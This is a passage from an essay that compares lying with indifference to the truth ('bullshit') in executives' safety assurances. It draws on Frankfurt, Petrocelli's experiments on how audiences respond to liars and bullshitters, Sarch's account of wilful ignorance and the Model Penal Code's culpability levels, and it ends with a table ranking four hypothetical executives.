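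Frankfurt wrote that a liar designs her falsehood "under the guidance of that truth", and her knowledge of the truth helps anyone trying to expose her. An employee can leak Carla's finding, or a court can order her to produce it. If nobody at Dev's company ran a test, there are no results to leak or produce. If his engineers did run tests, the company has a finding that Dev doesn't know, and an investigator who gets into its files is almost as well off as she would be with Carla's files.

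Reitsma thinks bullshit is also harder to prove, and in that respect worse. A liar has said something false in public, but someone who only insinuated it can protest, "I never actually said that!" The accuser then also has to show what the insinuation meant. Reitsma adds that it generally makes sense to set stiffer penalties for wrongs that are harder to detect, and that bullshitters waste more of other people's time.

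This argument applies to Hana but not directly to Dev, who explicitly said that his system was safe. Dev is hard to catch for another reason. A document may show what Carla believed, but an investigator has to work out what Dev would have said if the tests had gone differently. If investigators caught one liar in four but only one indifferent speaker in ten, the fine for indifference would have to be two and a half times as large to deter people equally. That would be a reason for a larger fine, but it wouldn't show that Dev is more to blame. Similarly, a town may fine people heavily for dumping rubbish because it seldom catches them, without thinking that dumping is worse than theft.

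The two philosophers give conflicting advice. Webber wants people to reproach bullshit less than lying, partly so that anyone who feels the need to deceive will choose the method that damages credibility less. But for safety assurances, this gives an executive a reason not to look at test results, since he knows he will face less blame if he hasn't seen them.

### Experiments on liars and bullshitters

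John Petrocelli, whose earlier experiments examined when people bullshit, has also studied how bullshit affects its audience. According to Dolan, he and his colleagues had found that people judge bullshitting less harshly than lying. They then wanted to know whether this tolerance makes people easier to mislead.

In *Lies and bullshit*, Petrocelli, Seta and Seta (2023) showed participants an advertisement for an invented gluten-free pizza, then told them that the advertiser was either a known liar or a known bullshitter. People warned about the bullshitter liked the pizza more than those warned about the liar, both immediately and later. After 14 days, the bullshitter's advertisement had about as much influence as the same advertisement in the control condition.

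The researchers were testing for a sleeper effect, in which a discredited message becomes more persuasive over time. They found one for both the liar and the bullshitter, and their data don't suggest that the warnings about the liar's dishonesty and the bullshitter's indifference faded at different rates. But participants discounted the bullshitter's claims less than the liar's from the start.

Dolan describes three later experiments by Petrocelli, Elijah Rice and Joseph Curran. In the first, 204 students used an 11-point scale to rate how true 42 statements were. Half of the statements were true. The researchers told the students that the statements came from an average person, a known liar or a known bullshitter. The students rated the average person's statements as most true and the liar's as least true, with the bullshitter's in between.

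The students could have been reasoning well when they chose that order. If someone is trying to tell you falsehoods, you have a reason to doubt what he says, whereas if he doesn't care whether it's true, his saying it gives you no reason to believe or doubt it, as the journalist's figures for Dev showed.

The second experiment, which is more troubling, used the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable if one has met it before. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* defends this tendency as reasonable when sources are mostly reliable, using a formal model to show that it then makes people's beliefs more accurate. The tendency does not help accuracy when the source is someone like Dev, who will repeat the same claim whatever the facts are.

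The 293 students in this experiment first read 66 statements, some of them twice, and said how interesting they were. Later they rated the truth of 88 statements, some new and some already seen, on a six-point scale. Some students learned that the author had instructions to include obvious lies, and others that the author was told to include statements with no regard for the truth. A control group heard only that some of the information was false. Half the students got their warning before they read anything, and half just before the final ratings.

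An early warning weakened the effect of repetition in every group. After a late warning, the students who had heard about lies and the control group gave the false statements lower truth ratings. Students who learned late that the author didn't care about the truth still rated the repeated false statements as highly truthful. Petrocelli says repetition had a stronger effect in this group than in any other.

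One explanation is that students expected fewer falsehoods from a bullshitter than from a liar. The third experiment, with 318 students, was meant to rule this out by telling one group that exactly half of the statements were false, another that half were lies, and a third that half were bullshit. The pattern was the same. But bullshit can be true, so a student who heard that half the statements were bullshit could still reasonably expect fewer than half to be false.

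Petrocelli also acknowledges as limits that the students reacted to a label rather than to anyone's behaviour, and that the statements were neutral trivia. A safety assurance matters more to listeners than trivia does, and an investigator who exposed Dev would normally say more than that he was a bullshitter.

Still, the results suggest that "he never checked" is a weak correction. It removes a reason for believing the assurance but, unlike "the tests failed", gives people no new belief to replace it, so they may go on believing it. A journalist who discovers what Dev did might therefore do better to report the 10% risk than his attitude.

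### Who is most to blame?

Criminal lawyers have long had to rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute wrote as a guide for state legislatures, distinguishes four. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists them from most to least culpable:

- **Purpose:** the person's conscious aim is to cause the harm.
- **Knowledge:** the person is aware of the facts that make the act wrong, or is practically certain that it will cause the harm.
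- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- **Negligence:** the person should be aware of such a risk but isn't.

For recklessness and negligence, the person must also fall far short of how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

We can place the executives in this order by what each one knew about the danger of his or her system. Carla doesn't want to hurt anybody, but she believes the system is dangerous, which puts her at the level of knowledge if she is right. Ben took reasonable care, so he isn't even negligent. Dev never thought about the risk, so he is negligent, two levels below Carla. If he had noticed his ignorance and spoken anyway, he would be reckless, one level below her. Indifference to the truth has no fixed place in this order because the levels depend on what a person is aware of, not what he cares about.

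The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch thinks that some ignorant people should be ranked as more blameworthy. In the main example in *Criminally Ignorant* (Sarch 2019), the chief executive of CarCo suspects that his managers are doctoring emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead and never to mention the subject to him again. The managers are in fact committing fraud, and American courts could treat the chief executive as if he had known.

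Ignorance is often a defence. Someone who punches what he takes to be a pillow may escape conviction for assault if it turns out to be a person. But Sarch argues that if ignorance always excused people, they would have an incentive to commit crimes without finding out what they were doing. He says a person is wilfully ignorant of a fact if he seriously suspects it and deliberately fails to take reasonable steps to find out whether it is true. Courts usually justify treating him as if he knew by saying that he is as culpable as someone who knew.

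To test that claim fairly, Sarch compares two people who are alike in every way except that one knows the fact and the other has chosen not to know it. Comparing people who differ in other ways could wrongly suggest that laziness is as bad as knowledge. For example, a secretary who knowingly helps with a fraud because her boss bullies her may be guilty but not very culpable, and a slightly lazy accountant could easily be as culpable as she is.

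Even with matched pairs, Sarch doesn't think the claim always holds. *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014) argues that the broad version, which many courts accept, covers too many people. In Sarch's narrower version, the ignorant person must also have breached a duty to inform himself, and the breach must be serious enough. Ferzan's review, *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant*, describes his view as two culpabilities that together equal knowledge. Roughly, the person is to blame both for taking the risk and for keeping himself ignorant of it.

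Suppose CarCo's chief executive tells reporters that his cars meet the legal limits. He only suspects that they don't, so he may not be lying on the traditional definition. If Sarch is right, he could still be as much to blame as a chief executive who had read the real results. That would remove much of the incentive to avoid the results under Webber's proposal, because a leader who did so to escape blame for lying would be about as much to blame as a liar.

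How likely the speaker thinks it is that his assurance is false matters less than whether he deliberately avoids finding out. Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes it is false. Sarch objects that this draws the line in the wrong place. A person who thinks there is a 60% chance that a suitcase contains drugs, and has no practical way to check, is only reckless, but one who puts the chance at 30% or 40% and makes sure he never finds out is wilfully ignorant, though the Code might not treat him as knowing.

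Dev meets neither of Sarch's conditions for wilful ignorance, since he had no suspicions and wasn't avoiding anything. Sarch denies that ordinary recklessness is as bad as knowledge, and doubts that negligence ever could be. But he allows some exceptions that could apply to leaders like Dev. He thinks courts should treat certain extreme failures to notice a risk as recklessness, which might cover a leader who launched one dangerous product after another without ever thinking to ask about safety. *Beyond Willful Ignorance* argues that some reckless ignorance can be as bad as knowledge, such as that of lawyers and accountants who find it convenient not to learn about their clients' fraud. An executive who vouched for products year after year, knowing he had no idea whether they were safe, might eventually be as much to blame as Carla.

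Dev still seems less to blame than Carla, even though he would have said "safe" if he had seen the failed tests and may only have been lucky not to see them. Carla faced the evidence that people might get hurt and decided to mislead them, a decision Dev never made. Criminal law generally punishes people for what they do, not for what they would have been willing to do, and that seems right for blame here too. But someone judging the two as people, perhaps before hiring one of them, could reasonably think they were equally bad.

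Dev's culpability also depends heavily on why he never asked. Sarch holds that a person is culpable to the extent that his action shows too little regard for other people's legally protected interests. If Dev didn't ask because he doesn't care whether customers get hurt, he shows almost as little regard for them as Carla does. If he cares about them but forgot to ask in the rush before the launch, he shows more regard for them.

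### Ranking the four executives

To compare the executives fairly, we assume that every system except Ana's is unsafe, that Carla would have said "safe" whatever her tests had shown, and that the facts eventually come out. In the table, 1 is the best rank. Ease of correction has two rows because finding an error and persuading people to stop believing it are different tasks.

| Scale | Ana, who checked and was right | Ben, who checked and was wrong | Carla, who lied | Dev, who never asked |
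|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | Joint 1 | Joint 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Damage to trust | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3, or level with Carla if he would have ignored failed tests |
| What listeners learn from the assurance | Joint 1 | Joint 1 | Joint 3 | Joint 3 |
| Correction: finding the error | No error | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Correction: changing people's minds | No error | Joint 1 | Joint 1 | 3 |

Ben's honest mistake is the worst of the three in one way, because no reasonable test would have found the fault in his system, so people may learn of it only when somebody gets hurt. An ordinary test would probably reveal the danger in Dev's system, and Carla already has the test result in her files, though she will try to keep it secret. But once Ben learns of the fault, he will want to tell everyone.

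Dev is alone in last place only in the final row. That ranking is tentative because it rests on Petrocelli's trivia experiments and on using the control group, who were told only that some statements were false, to represent people misled by an honest mistake.

The table compares single assurances, but Frankfurt was more concerned about bullshit as a habit throughout society. Indifference could do more total damage than lying by being more common. In the journalist's example, if 10% of executives say "safe" whatever the facts and the rest check carefully, an unknown executive's word should still raise her confidence to 97.8%. If 50% do, the figure is 94.1%. So if one executive in ten were a liar and five in ten were indifferent, the indifferent ones would do far more to make the word "safe" less reliable, even though a liar and an indifferent executive each did the same damage individually.

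We might expect indifference to be more common than lying, because a speaker can be indifferent without knowing anything about the subject and can expect only a mild reaction if people find out. But nobody has counted how many safety assurances are lies and how many come from people who never asked whether they were true.
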